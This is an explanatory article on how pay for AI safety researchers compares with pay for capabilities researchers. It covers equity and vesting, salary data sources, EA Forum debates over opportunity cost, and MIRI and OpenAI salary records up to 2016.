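# Pay of AI safety researchers compared with capabilities researchers

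## How AI researchers are paid and where the figures come from

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Capabilities research aims to make the same systems more capable. People in both fields tend to have similar training, usually in computer science, mathematics or physics, and many could do either job. In the 2020s, the companies that build the most capable systems began to pay researchers far more than universities or charities can, so a researcher's choice of field and employer can now greatly affect their lifetime earnings. It is hard to tell whether doing safety work lowers a researcher's pay, because nobody publishes pay by research topic, and the largest part of that pay may be shares whose value changes from month to month.

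### Safety and capabilities researchers

A safety researcher works mainly to understand, test or reduce the risks of AI systems. This work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and dangerous-capability evaluation (testing whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment team, an Interpretability team and a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. A capabilities researcher works mainly to make AI systems more capable. This work includes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text; reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards; and the engineering that makes training faster.

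Some jobs involve both safety and capabilities research. The best-known example is work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety researchers did much of the early work on the method, which *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls the core of ChatGPT's success. This is because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, the training makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, which companies want whether or not they worry about catastrophe.

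Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) deals with the overlap between safety and capabilities research by sorting the company's work into three areas. "Capabilities" covers work that makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF. "Alignment science" covers checking whether those methods work. Anthropic counts RLHF as real safety research, mainly because later safety techniques built on it, but also because safety work that makes a product more valuable gives developers a reason to fund more of it. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells the product, though that doesn't affect the point about later techniques.

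Some evidence suggests that a project's label is a weak guide to its effect. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that around half of the benchmarks tracked it closely. More capable models tended to score better on alignment and truthfulness but worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and weaponization risk. The paper studied benchmarks rather than jobs, but a researcher who raises an alignment score may partly be building a better model, and commercial teams pay for that skill.

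Counting RLHF specialists as safety researchers probably raises the average pay for safety research. Under the "main work" test, someone who studies where RLHF fails counts as a safety researcher, while someone who uses it to improve a chatbot counts as a capabilities researcher. Which of these a person does is seldom clear from a job title.

Four kinds of employer hire safety researchers:

- Nonprofits, such as Redwood Research and METR in California, which live mostly on donations and grants.
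- Universities, which employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students.
- Government institutes, of which the UK's AI Security Institute is the best known.
- Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Capabilities researchers work mainly at frontier labs and other technology companies, with some in universities and very few at nonprofits. Comparing the two groups' average pay therefore mixes differences in pay between types of research with differences in pay between employers. A safety researcher at a charity may earn less than a capabilities researcher at a lab even if the lab pays its safety staff the same as everyone else.

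### Salary, options and shares

Base salary is yearly cash pay before bonuses and shares. Total compensation adds bonuses and the yearly value of shares. Equity is ownership in the employer given as pay, mostly as stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share later at the exercise price, which the company fixes when it grants the option. Options are probably the most common form of equity pay, according to *Do You Know the Tax Implications of Equity-Based Compensation?*, a guide from the accounting firm Porte Brown. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, describes an RSU in *Understanding the various types of equity-based compensation awards* as the employer's promise to deliver a share, or its value in cash, after set conditions are met.

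In an invented example, Ana joins a private lab on a base salary of $250,000, which stays the same for four years. She also receives 40,000 options with an exercise price of $5, the value of a share on that day. The options vest, or become hers, gradually over four years, with a one-year cliff, the minimum stay before any vest. If she leaves after eleven months, she keeps none. At twelve months, 10,000 vest at once, and the rest vest monthly.

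Technology start-ups have for decades normally made employees wait a year before the first quarter of their equity grant vests, a wait known as a cliff, as Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* notes. Competition for researchers has begun to weaken this practice. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

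After two years Ana has 20,000 vested options, and a share is worth $25. Her exercise price is $5, so on paper she has gained $20 per option, or $400,000. She cannot spend it because the company is not listed on a stock market. The lab then holds a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company can sell some shares, and lets each person sell 20% of what has vested. Ana sells 4,000 shares and clears $80,000 before tax.

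The 20% is realistic because it is the median limit for current staff in the tender offers that the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2025) worked on. Anthropic set the same limit in a 2025 buyback, in which people with at least two years' service could sell up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By February 2026, the company was planning another sale for staff at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

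At the end of Ana's fourth year, the lab lists on the stock market at $40 a share. Her gain on her remaining 36,000 options, above their exercise price, is $1.26 million. A lock-up temporarily stops her from selling. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US government's investor guide *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*. When hers ends, the share price has fallen to $30 and her gain to $900,000.

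Lock-ups, which restrict when staff can sell their shares after a company goes public, vary in practice. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). It let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. They can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*).

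Ana's total compensation was $300,000 per year if the lab described her grant as $200,000 of stock over four years. At the listing price, and counting the $80,000 from the tender offer, it was $585,000 per year. At the price on the day her lock-up ended, it was $495,000. Each figure is defensible, and a survey or news story could use any of them without explaining which. Official accounts differ in the same way, because companies must estimate the value of equity when they grant it, whereas US tax law counts it when it vests or when the employee exercises it. The IRS's *Equity (Stock)* (2024), a guide for the US tax authority's auditors, warns that large discrepancies are common.

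With RSUs, Ana would have paid no exercise price, and her units would have kept some value even if the shares had fallen below $5, which would have made options worthless. She would probably have received fewer RSUs than options, and she might have waited longer for them. Most US private companies deliver RSUs only after the employee has served the required time and the company has been listed or sold, according to Baker McKenzie's *Tax and legal considerations for global tender offers* (2025).

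A nonprofit can offer none of this because it has no shareholders, and US law forbids a charity to pass its profits to private individuals. It can pay a good salary and even a bonus, as long as the amount is reasonable for the work. A nonprofit may control a company that issues shares, as OpenAI's does, but then the equity comes from the company. Universities and government institutes do not pay in shares either. A safety researcher at any of these employers has a fairly predictable income and no chance of a gain like Ana's.

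### Where the figures come from

For US nonprofits, the main source is Form 990, a public yearly tax filing. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a nonprofit must name all its officers, directors and trustees, up to 20 key employees (people with certain responsibilities who receive more than $150,000), and its five best-paid other staff above $100,000. An ordinary researcher usually appears only as one of those five. The list may cover nearly everyone at a group of eight, but at a group of sixty it leaves out most of the research staff and leans towards managers and senior scientists. Form 990 also reports the total wage bill, as GRF CPAs' *Decipher the Form 990 Sections on Compensation Reporting* describes. Dividing that total by the number of employees gives a rough average, which is too low if many people worked part-time or left during the year.

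Job titles on the form are free text, according to the Nonprofit Open Data Collective's *IRS 990 Nonprofit Compensation Database*, so two people with the same duties may have very different titles. The figures are also old by the time they are published, which matters because pay in this market has changed fast. An organisation reports pay for the calendar year that ended during its fiscal year, according to Kahn Litwin's *Form 990 compensation information*, so a filing for the fiscal year ending in June 2025 shows pay from 2024. The organisation then has until November 2025 to file, or until May 2026 with an extension. A salary from January 2024 can therefore take more than two years to become public.

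Companies file nothing like Form 990 for ordinary staff, but US visa records provide some of the missing pay data. An employer that wants to hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa must first send the Department of Labor an application that includes the wage, and the department publishes the data. The figures cover only base salary, not bonuses or equity, as VnExpress' *What top US tech firms pay their employees* notes. Ana's would be $250,000 every year, whatever happened to her options. The records also leave out American citizens and permanent residents, and an application does not prove that a hire followed. h1bdata.info's *H1B Database 2025* (2025), which indexes 4.8 million of these records, cautions that they do not show what the employer meant to use each one for.

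The occupational categories in H-1B data are a bigger obstacle. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, 59.7% of applications for new H-1B employment at Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple fell under "Software Developers" and only 6.0% under "Computer & Information Research Scientists", according to *AI and H 1B Visas* (2026), a brief from NFAP, a US policy institute. OpenAI's 63 filings for fiscal 2026 follow a similar pattern. The largest groups were software developers (23), data scientists (8) and project managers (6), according to America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Employers' own job titles may be no more useful. Ellis' *Openai, INC. — H-1B Visa Sponsorship Data* (2026) includes a 2017 filing for a "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe either an interpretability researcher or someone who speeds up training runs.

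Salaries in visa filings may also be below the market rate. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank that leans towards labour, argues that most H-1B employers use weak wage rules to pay less than the market rate, especially the companies that hire the most H-1B workers. This seems likely to apply less to a frontier lab competing for a few dozen specialists, though how far it applies is unclear.

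Job advertisements are more useful for telling the two groups apart because they describe the work. California, home to several frontier labs, has required most employers since 2023 to include a salary range. The range does not show what the person hired is paid, since they may start at either end of it or negotiate above it, and the law does not require a figure for equity. According to International Business Times, one Anthropic advertisement from May 2024, for an administrative post, listed a maximum salary more than a third above the minimum and described equity only as a major part of total pay.

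Stock-market filings have the opposite fault, because they cover equity well and individuals badly. A company that lists its shares must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and details of the options it has granted. The prospectus gives individual pay for a few top executives and combines the figures for everyone else. Readers can calculate an average holding per employee from Anthropic's prospectus, but that average combines researchers with lawyers and sales staff, and people who joined in 2022 with people who joined last summer. Start date makes a large difference to these holdings. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that the roughly 940 people employed at the end of 2024 stood to gain the most, out of a workforce that had grown to about 5,300 by September 2026. If a lab's safety team hired earlier than its capabilities team,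 its members could be much richer even if the lab never favoured them, and the prospectus would not show this.

Outside firms use models to estimate how equity is spread among staff. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic staff had equity worth over $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimated roughly 2,800, even though it included former employees. Part of the gap arises because Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company valuation. International Business Times reported both estimates.

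Salary websites such as Levels.fyi and Glassdoor rely largely on volunteers who enter their own pay. People who have just received a large offer may be more likely to contribute, and a small safety team may have only two or three entries, or none. Contributors value equity in a private company at whatever they believe it is worth. Other sites republish the government's visa records, so agreement among them on a lab's median salary is not independent confirmation.

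### Earning less and earning little

The opportunity cost of a job is what a person gives up by not taking the best other job open to them. If a researcher earns $200,000 at a nonprofit and could have earned $500,000 at a lab, the opportunity cost is $300,000 a year.

That researcher is making a large financial sacrifice but still earns about three times as much as a typical full-time American worker. A doctoral student in AI safety on a $45,000 stipend, whose only other offer was a doctorate in another field at the same stipend, earns little but gives up no income by choosing safety. When people argue about whether safety work pays badly, one side is often considering what researchers earn and the other what they give up.

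Opportunity cost is also the harder of the two to measure, because tax and visa records cover the jobs people took or applied for, but not the offers they refused. It can also change after the choice is made. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. A safety researcher who turned down an Anthropic offer in 2024 to work at a nonprofit knew much less about what they were giving up. Weinberg notes that outsiders then had little reason to imagine how big the company would become. The options in that offer have since multiplied in value.

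## Three views on what safety work costs

How much pay a safety researcher gives up depends on the job they would otherwise have, and people who argue about the cost seldom have the same job in mind. Some hold that safety researchers still give up a great deal, because they could earn several times more in capabilities research. Others hold that the sacrifice ended around 2018, and that safety researchers are now well paid and have a financial interest in the idea that AI is dangerous. A third view is that the cost depends on who employs the researcher and what other work they could do.

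Much of the debate has taken place on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Several participants work or have worked in AI safety, so they know some of the salaries first-hand but also have a personal stake in the debate.

### Why safety work might still cost a lot

*Who aligns the alignment researchers*, a 2023 forum post, makes the fullest version of this case. It assumes that an AI researcher can choose between alignment and capabilities. Companies can sell what capabilities researchers produce, but alignment work earns money only when it happens to improve a product. Investors therefore put far more money into capabilities, capabilities jobs pay more, and a researcher who chooses alignment gives up income.

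The post illustrates the loss with two hypothetical choices. A researcher who takes a doctorate on a $35,000 stipend instead of a junior software job at $123,000 forgoes $440,000 over five years. A researcher who does independent alignment work for $90,000 instead of a capabilities job at $250,000 forgoes $160,000 a year. The doctorate is a poor example, because a doctorate in any other branch of computer science would mean forgoing about as much. The second example is better because it compares safety work with capabilities work, but both salaries are invented.

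The post also considers whether a lower risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would make up for the researcher's $440,000 loss. Economists estimate that the average person values their own life at $5 million to $8 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that their work will cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. The benefit to them is 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or $16,250. If they value their life at five times the average, the benefit is $81,250, still less than a fifth of the loss. The benefit exceeds the loss only if they also care about some 150 other people, each a tenth as much as themselves. Few individuals could expect to reduce the risk by nearly that much, so by this estimate a mostly self-interested researcher would take the capabilities job.

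All of this assumes that there is a pay gap. The author could not find salary figures for the two kinds of work, and conceded that the whole post might depend on this point. The author instead cited funding of roughly $10 billion in total for alignment, against $50 billion that investors and companies meant to put into AI in 2023 alone. This is weak evidence about salaries, because much of the $50 billion was for turning existing models into products, as the author recognised, and a field with little money can still pay well if it employs few people.

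In *Alfredo Parra's quick takes*, Parra asked why effective altruists with high incomes in AI seemed less likely to donate, and the replies offer more direct testimony. One participant answered that many people in technical safety careers could earn "at least twice as much" if pay were their main aim. Another knew people who were making hundreds of thousands a year and could be making millions. The alternative job they had in mind was often in finance, where machine-learning skills are also well paid, and one participant guessed that most safety staff at industry labs could get a very well-paid post at a top firm. These people were explaining why they might not owe further donations, so they had some reason to give a high estimate of the sacrifice.

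Pay at the top of the market gives the argument some support. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers who can get extraordinary pay and choose among rival companies, but calls them "a small group". A safety researcher who could join that group gives up a very large amount of money by working for a charity, though the average safety researcher may not be giving up that much.

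### Safety as a well-paid career

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the opposite case most bluntly, in an essay that the firm published on its site on June 6, 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, reported on it the same day. Andreessen borrows a distinction that economists draw from the American prohibition of alcohol, between Baptists, who supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers, who supported it because they made money from illegal drink.

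Andreessen argues that AI safety has become a profession, and that universities, think tanks and activist groups pay its members to attack AI, which gives them a financial stake in public fear. He concludes that some apparent "Baptists" (sincere believers) are "bootleggers" (people who profit): "They are paid to be doomers". He gives no salaries, and his argument doesn't depend on high ones. It would apply to anyone paid for safety work, including someone who turned down five times as much elsewhere. To show that safety researchers give up no income, he would also have to show that they could not earn more in another job.

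Others have supplied that premise. A participant in Parra's thread doubted that most people working in AI could earn more elsewhere, and thought they often earned more than they would in other fields. David T, commenting in January 2026 under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by three founders of an AI start-up, argued that hardly any other charitable cause has donors rich enough to pay junior researchers at a rate of more than $200,000 a year. In David T's view, the large difference in earning power is between people with strong views about AI, on either side, and people with strong views about malaria or factory farming.

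The most plausible version of this view is that early safety researchers gave up a lot, but that this changed around 2018. Neither Andreessen nor David T names a year, though David T says that warning of doom "has become" lucrative, which implies that it once was not.

The comparison with other causes is fair, but it can make ordinary salaries seem high. Parra described the well-paid people in AI as "easily top 1%". A participant put the threshold for the top 1% at $65,000, which makes sense only as a worldwide figure. The participant said this was roughly what a marginal safety researcher earned, meaning one whom funders would only just choose to support. The same person gave the average rent for a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco as $2,962 a month, which would take more than half of that salary before tax.

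### The same job at different costs

The remaining view is that safety work has no single opportunity cost, because employers pay very different amounts for it and researchers have very different alternatives. David T took this position too, writing in a later comment that the cost exists only for people with a good chance of a comparable job at an AI company or a very senior one outside AI. David T argued that some people do have such a chance, but that anyone who thinks everyone at a safety nonprofit does has to show it.

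A thought experiment in Parra's thread illustrates how two colleagues on the same salary can give up very different amounts. Belinda and her twin graduate with identical grades and skills. The twin joins a safety organisation at $75,000, while Belinda joins an AI company at $1 million. After three years Belinda moves to the safety organisation, where both now earn $100,000. Belinda could return to her old pay at any time, so she gives up $900,000 a year. Her twin's experience is too specialised to interest other employers, so the twin gives up much less.

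The participant who invented the twins wanted to show that forgone pay is a poor substitute for donations. Someone else objected that the twin, who had the same abilities as Belinda, could presumably have had a $1 million job too. If so, she gave up around $2.7 million in her first three years, while Belinda gave up nothing. Safety work can narrow a person's options, and comparing their pay with that of the jobs open to them today then leaves out most of what they gave up.

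The pay gap may also overstate what people give up by taking the lower-paid job. Another participant pointed out that such a job often brings less stress, more free time, pleasanter colleagues or a sense of purpose. If one person earns 100 for work they find meaningful and another earns 200 for work they dislike, the first person's better working life makes up for part of the difference. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate how much these benefits are worth in money, and the amount would vary a good deal from person to person.

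### Two salaries at MIRI

All three views appeared in an early 2026 exchange about two named people. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) had argued that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers no testable evidence for its thesis. The essay does not discuss anyone's pay. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims eventually to have AI do all economically valuable work.

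Pay came up only after Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum. On January 28, 2026, Nick Laing commented that it was hard to trust arguments against AI risk from people whose business was to speed AI up. Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged Grilo to share the essay, replied that the logic "cuts both ways". Bouchard said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would very likely stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low. Bouchard added that Yudkowsky and Soares's experience "isn't really transferable to anything else", whereas the Mechanize founders could move into safety.

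Bouchard later explained that this was meant to show how easily anyone can accuse an opponent of holding a view because it pays, not to make that accusation. Bouchard was willing to give both sides the benefit of the doubt.

Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, answered the next day that $235,000 was "not very much money", later adding that this meant in the context of the AI industry. Kwa had earned close to that as a self-described unproductive intern. Kwa put the starting salary of a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with dangerous capabilities, at $310,000 to $460,000, plus probably $500,000 in equity. The nonprofit METR advertised up to $450,000 for senior researchers, so Kwa thought $600,000 was reasonable for someone with 20 years' experience. Kwa contrasted this with Matthew Barnett, who would probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

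Ben Stevenson quoted the remarks that $235,000 and $600,000 were not much money and replied, "This is false." Kwa agreed that the sums were large on a global scale, but thought that Yudkowsky's salary was probably not much more than he could earn elsewhere. Another member, Larks, objected that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares would otherwise be earning the median world wage. Stevenson then accepted Kwa's point about Yudkowsky's other options. He and Kwa still disagreed about whether Yudkowsky was right to accept that much, but that question concerns how a charity should behave and doesn't affect how much pay he gives up by doing his job.

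So most of these statements are true at the same time. A salary of $235,000 can be modest for an AI engineer in California, very high for a charity and enormous by world standards. Kwa compared it with what Soares might earn in other jobs, while Stevenson and David T compared it with what most other people earn.

Kwa's comparison with OpenAI is unclear because Kwa didn't specify whether the $500,000 in equity was for one year or for a whole grant. If it was for one year, the job pays $810,000 to $960,000 a year, well above Yudkowsky's salary. If the grant vests over four years, the job pays $435,000 to $585,000 a year, a little less than Yudkowsky's salary and roughly double Soares'. More importantly, the OpenAI job is also in safety. If Kwa's figures are right, Soares may be giving up money by working at MIRI, but he could earn it without leaving safety research. That is evidence about the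 cost of working for a nonprofit, and it fits the view of safety as a well-paid career at least as well as the view of it as a sacrifice.

The remark about Barnett adds a comparison with a company founder. Barnett agreed that he stood to profit far more from his position than Yudkowsky did from his. But the billions Kwa cited depended on Mechanize succeeding, and most researchers who turn down capabilities work are turning down a salaried job. Grilo argued that a small chance of a fortune is also worth less to a person than its average value suggests. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending. If so, a 1% chance of having 100 times as much to spend adds about 0.05 to well-being (0.01 × ln 100), while the certainty of having twice as much adds about 0.69 (ln 2), even though the average amounts are almost the same. A safety researcher who passes up a small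 chance of great wealth therefore loses less than the headline figure implies.

The participants did contradict one another about whether skills transfer. Bouchard and Guy Raveh thought that what Yudkowsky and Soares had learned at MIRI was useless elsewhere. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares lose very little pay by working in their present jobs, and they resemble Belinda's twin. Kwa thought it plausible that both could do mathematical work in either capabilities or safety. The evidence about Soares favours Kwa's view. RobertM pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, and thought Soares could return to industry and earn more after a few weeks of study. David T, who was sceptical about MIRI staff in general, accepted that Soares had well-paid alternatives.

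Yudkowsky's case is harder to settle, since he has no comparable record in industry. Barnett guessed that Yudkowsky could easily earn $600,000 a year in work unrelated to AI risk. RobertM thought that Yudkowsky's market value as a writer was well above his recent pay, but admitted that this was harder to demonstrate. Neither mentioned an actual offer. Another participant, Nick K., compared him with an equally prominent figure in AI who was optimistic about it, and argued that someone who warns of doom bears a "huge opportunity cost" by comparison. This may well be true, but that opportunity cost comes from holding an opinion in public, and most safety researchers are not public figures.

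Bouchard and Kwa also disagreed about whether the money depends on belief in doom. Kwa expected donors who shared Yudkowsky's outlook to keep giving if he decided that extinction was unlikely and turned to some other aspect of alignment. Yudkowsky noted that he had changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter that alignment might need work, when the plan had been to build advanced AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he declared that technical research would not succeed in time, and MIRI shifted mostly to public warnings. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they are poor evidence of how donors would react if he became less alarmed.

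Michael Dickens had believed that a donor asked MIRI to pay Yudkowsky $600,000 so that he could afford to change his mind. Yudkowsky replied that the donor had instead made him a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, partly to give him savings after years in which he was "not paid very much at all". His salary therefore excludes part of what he has received for his work, and looking only at a well-paid year misses the income he may have gone without earlier.

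### The facts in dispute

The three views disagree on five questions of fact:

- What did early researchers give up? Yudkowsky's low pay in MIRI's first years was a sacrifice only if someone else would have paid him more at the time. If early researchers had few such offers, the claim that the sacrifice ended around 2018 exaggerates how much things changed.
- What do nonprofits pay now? The METR figure that Kwa cited is the top of a range at one organisation. On its jobs board, Effective Altruism has listed a research scientist post at the nonprofit Truthful AI for $150,000 to $275,000. The Effective Altruism listing for a research engineer at the Center for AI Safety offered $140,000 to $200,000. All of these are far above the $65,000 mentioned in Parra's thread.
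- Do labs pay safety and capabilities researchers differently? If they pay both the same, a researcher who can get hired by a lab can do safety work at no cost, and any loss comes from choosing a different employer.
- Do shares count, and at what price? One participant in Parra's thread thought that finance tended to pay better than AI, but that OpenAI and Anthropic might pay more for someone who valued their shares well above the market price of the time. The proposal in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, that labs stop using shares to pay the staff who assess risk, would also change little if those shares were worth little.
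- Which other job was available? The people in these threads measured safety pay against jobs at labs, trading firms, software companies and other charities, and against founding a start-up. Soares could probably have had at least one of the better-paid jobs. For most safety researchers, nobody has published the offers they turned down.

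## What safety researchers gave up before 2018

Very few people did AI safety research for a living before 2018, and most of the public pay records for them come from one US nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name in 2013. Its Forms 990 list the pay of its leading staff. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the other well-known early centre, was part of a university and filed no such form.

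It is unclear whether the Singularity Institute's first staff count as safety researchers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's stated purpose on its tax form from 2000 to 2006 as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and trying to build a self-improving AI is capabilities research. But the institute never built one, and much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work there was about why such a system might be dangerous and how to prevent that. It seems fair to call him a safety researcher from the mid-2000s at least.

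### Salaries at the Singularity Institute

The institute paid Yudkowsky in research grants from 2002 to 2005 and put him on a salary in 2006, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's reading of its tax forms, posted on the discussion site LessWrong. An earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), reports that his pay rose 20% in 2008 and 7.8% in 2009, to the $95,550 shown on that year's form. That works out to about $74,000 in 2007 and $89,000 in 2008.

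The 2009 figure is too high because, as Yudkowsky explained, the payroll company counted his January 2010 pay in the previous tax year. The figure equals exactly thirteen payments of $7,350, which fits his explanation and implies an annual salary of $88,200. He probably had no rise that year.

Other staff earned much less. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed representatives of the institute in February 2011 and published his notes. According to the rough estimates in Karnofsky (2011), Yudkowsky made about $80,000 a year, Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer around $50,000 and Anna Salamon, who was trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals, $36,000. Three others, including the research fellow Peter de Blanc, received room and board plus $1,500 a month, and the remaining visiting fellows received only room and board.

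For later years, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces the pay data from the forms. The table converts a selection of salaries into 2017 dollars using US consumer prices. (Adding roughly a third gives 2026 prices.)

| Name | Year | Pay at the time | In 2017 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2009 | $88,200 | $101,000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2011 | $80,000 | $87,000 |
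| Michael Vassar | 2011 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| Anna Salamon | 2011 | $36,000 | $39,000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2014 | $103,120 | $107,000 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | 2014 | $67,000 | $69,000 |
| Nate Soares | 2015 | $66,250 | $69,000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2017 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Nate Soares | 2017 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

According to US labour statistics, the median salary of a software developer was about $90,000 in 2010 and $104,000 in 2017. Adjusted for inflation to 2017 prices, it stayed close to $100,000 throughout, which makes it a convenient benchmark. Developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the institute was based, earned more.

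By that measure Yudkowsky earned about as much as a typical American developer in 2009 and somewhat more by 2017. Muehlhauser and Soares, who ran the institute one after the other, earned about two-thirds as much as a typical developer. Salamon earned well under half as much, and slightly less than the typical full-time American worker.

The pay gap is wider when measured by the hour. Yudkowsky and Vassar reported working 60 hours a week, according to *SIAI Fundraising*. With those hours, Yudkowsky earned about $28 an hour in 2009, while a median developer working 40 hours a week earned about $42. Muehlhauser reported earning $48,000 a year in the early 2010s for 60-hour weeks, or $15.38 an hour. The staff estimated their own hours, however, and many developers also work more than 40 hours a week.

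From 2014 to 2017, MIRI listed only officers and directors on its forms. It would also have had to list ordinary staff paid more than $100,000, so it probably paid no ordinary researcher more than that, at a time when half of American developers earned about that much or more.

### The jobs open to early researchers

Whether these salaries were a sacrifice depends on what the staff could have earned elsewhere, which LessWrong readers disagreed about in 2011. *SIAI* suggested that Yudkowsky could make "a fair amount more" as a developer in private industry. Its author had expected him to earn around $70,000, a programmer's salary reduced because the employer was a charity. It also warned that future research fellows would probably have to accept less than the market rate, or nothing, and advised the institute to move somewhere cheaper.

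A commenter on the earlier draft took the opposite view, accusing Yudkowsky of living in "relative luxury" on donors' money and sacrificing nothing for what he claimed to believe. Yudkowsky had written that he spent roughly what he earned, mostly on housing and healthy food for himself and his girlfriend, and wasn't saving for retirement. The dispute was about whether he earned too much for a charity employee, and it left open whether he could have earned more elsewhere.

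Yudkowsky may not have been able to earn much more at the time, as he had no degree and no record in industry. He had begun to design a programming language, Flare, which the institute thought could have been impressive, but he dropped it as the wrong problem to work on. A software company might still have hired him, since such firms were less strict about degrees than most employers. In that case he gave up perhaps a few tens of thousands of dollars a year; otherwise he gave up nothing and may even have gained.

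Karnofsky had similar doubts about the rest of the team. He told the institute that he found few of its achievements impressive. It had no patents or commercially viable inventions, and its publications were in philosophy. The institute replied that it had often changed direction and was now trying to get into academic journals. Karnofsky was judging whether the team could make advanced AI safe, which is a much harder test than getting a job at a software company. The institute also mentioned that Google had hired a friend of its community to work on general AI and might soon hire another. That suggests some people in the community had good job options, though it doesn't show that the institute's own staff did.

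Lack of money explains only part of the low pay. In 2010 the institute took in about $915,000 and spent $645,000, according to ProPublica. Staff told Karnofsky in early 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more funding and liked to keep a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. They had reason to be careful, with less than a year's spending in reserve. Still, the institute could have afforded to double Salamon's salary, so her low pay was probably partly a choice by her or the institute.

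The strongest argument against calling early safety work a great sacrifice is that companies began to compete hard for deep-learning researchers only after 2012, when a neural network built by three University of Toronto researchers beat older image-recognition methods by a wide margin. By 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, as Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported from interviews with people who worked at large technology companies or had considered their offers. Element AI, a Canadian lab, estimated that 22,000 people worldwide had the skills for serious AI research. That was about twice as many as a year earlier, but demand was growing faster.

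Highly paid jobs in AI capabilities research hardly existed in 2005, so people who joined the Singularity Institute that year gave up ordinary careers in software or at universities. They also gave up the chance to become deep-learning experts before the boom, though few people in any field saw it coming. The institute's work was mostly mathematics, logic and philosophy, so its staff didn't pick up the skills that companies later paid so much for.

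Soares, who had worked at Google before he joined MIRI in 2014, is the clearest case of someone who gave up a lot. From 2015 to 2017, he earned about $100,000 less in total than a median developer. His real loss was probably several times larger, because Google paid its engineers well above the median and gave them shares. The bottom of the range that Metz reported was about $230,000 a year more than Soares earned, but that range was for AI specialists, and he would first have had to become one.

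### OpenAI's first year

The best-known figures on nonprofit AI pay before 2018 come from the 2016 Form 990 of OpenAI, then a nonprofit whose stated aims included helping the world "build safe AI technology". In 2016, its first full year, OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million and the research scientist Ian Goodfellow, who started in March, $808,243, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who joined in June, received $425,000.

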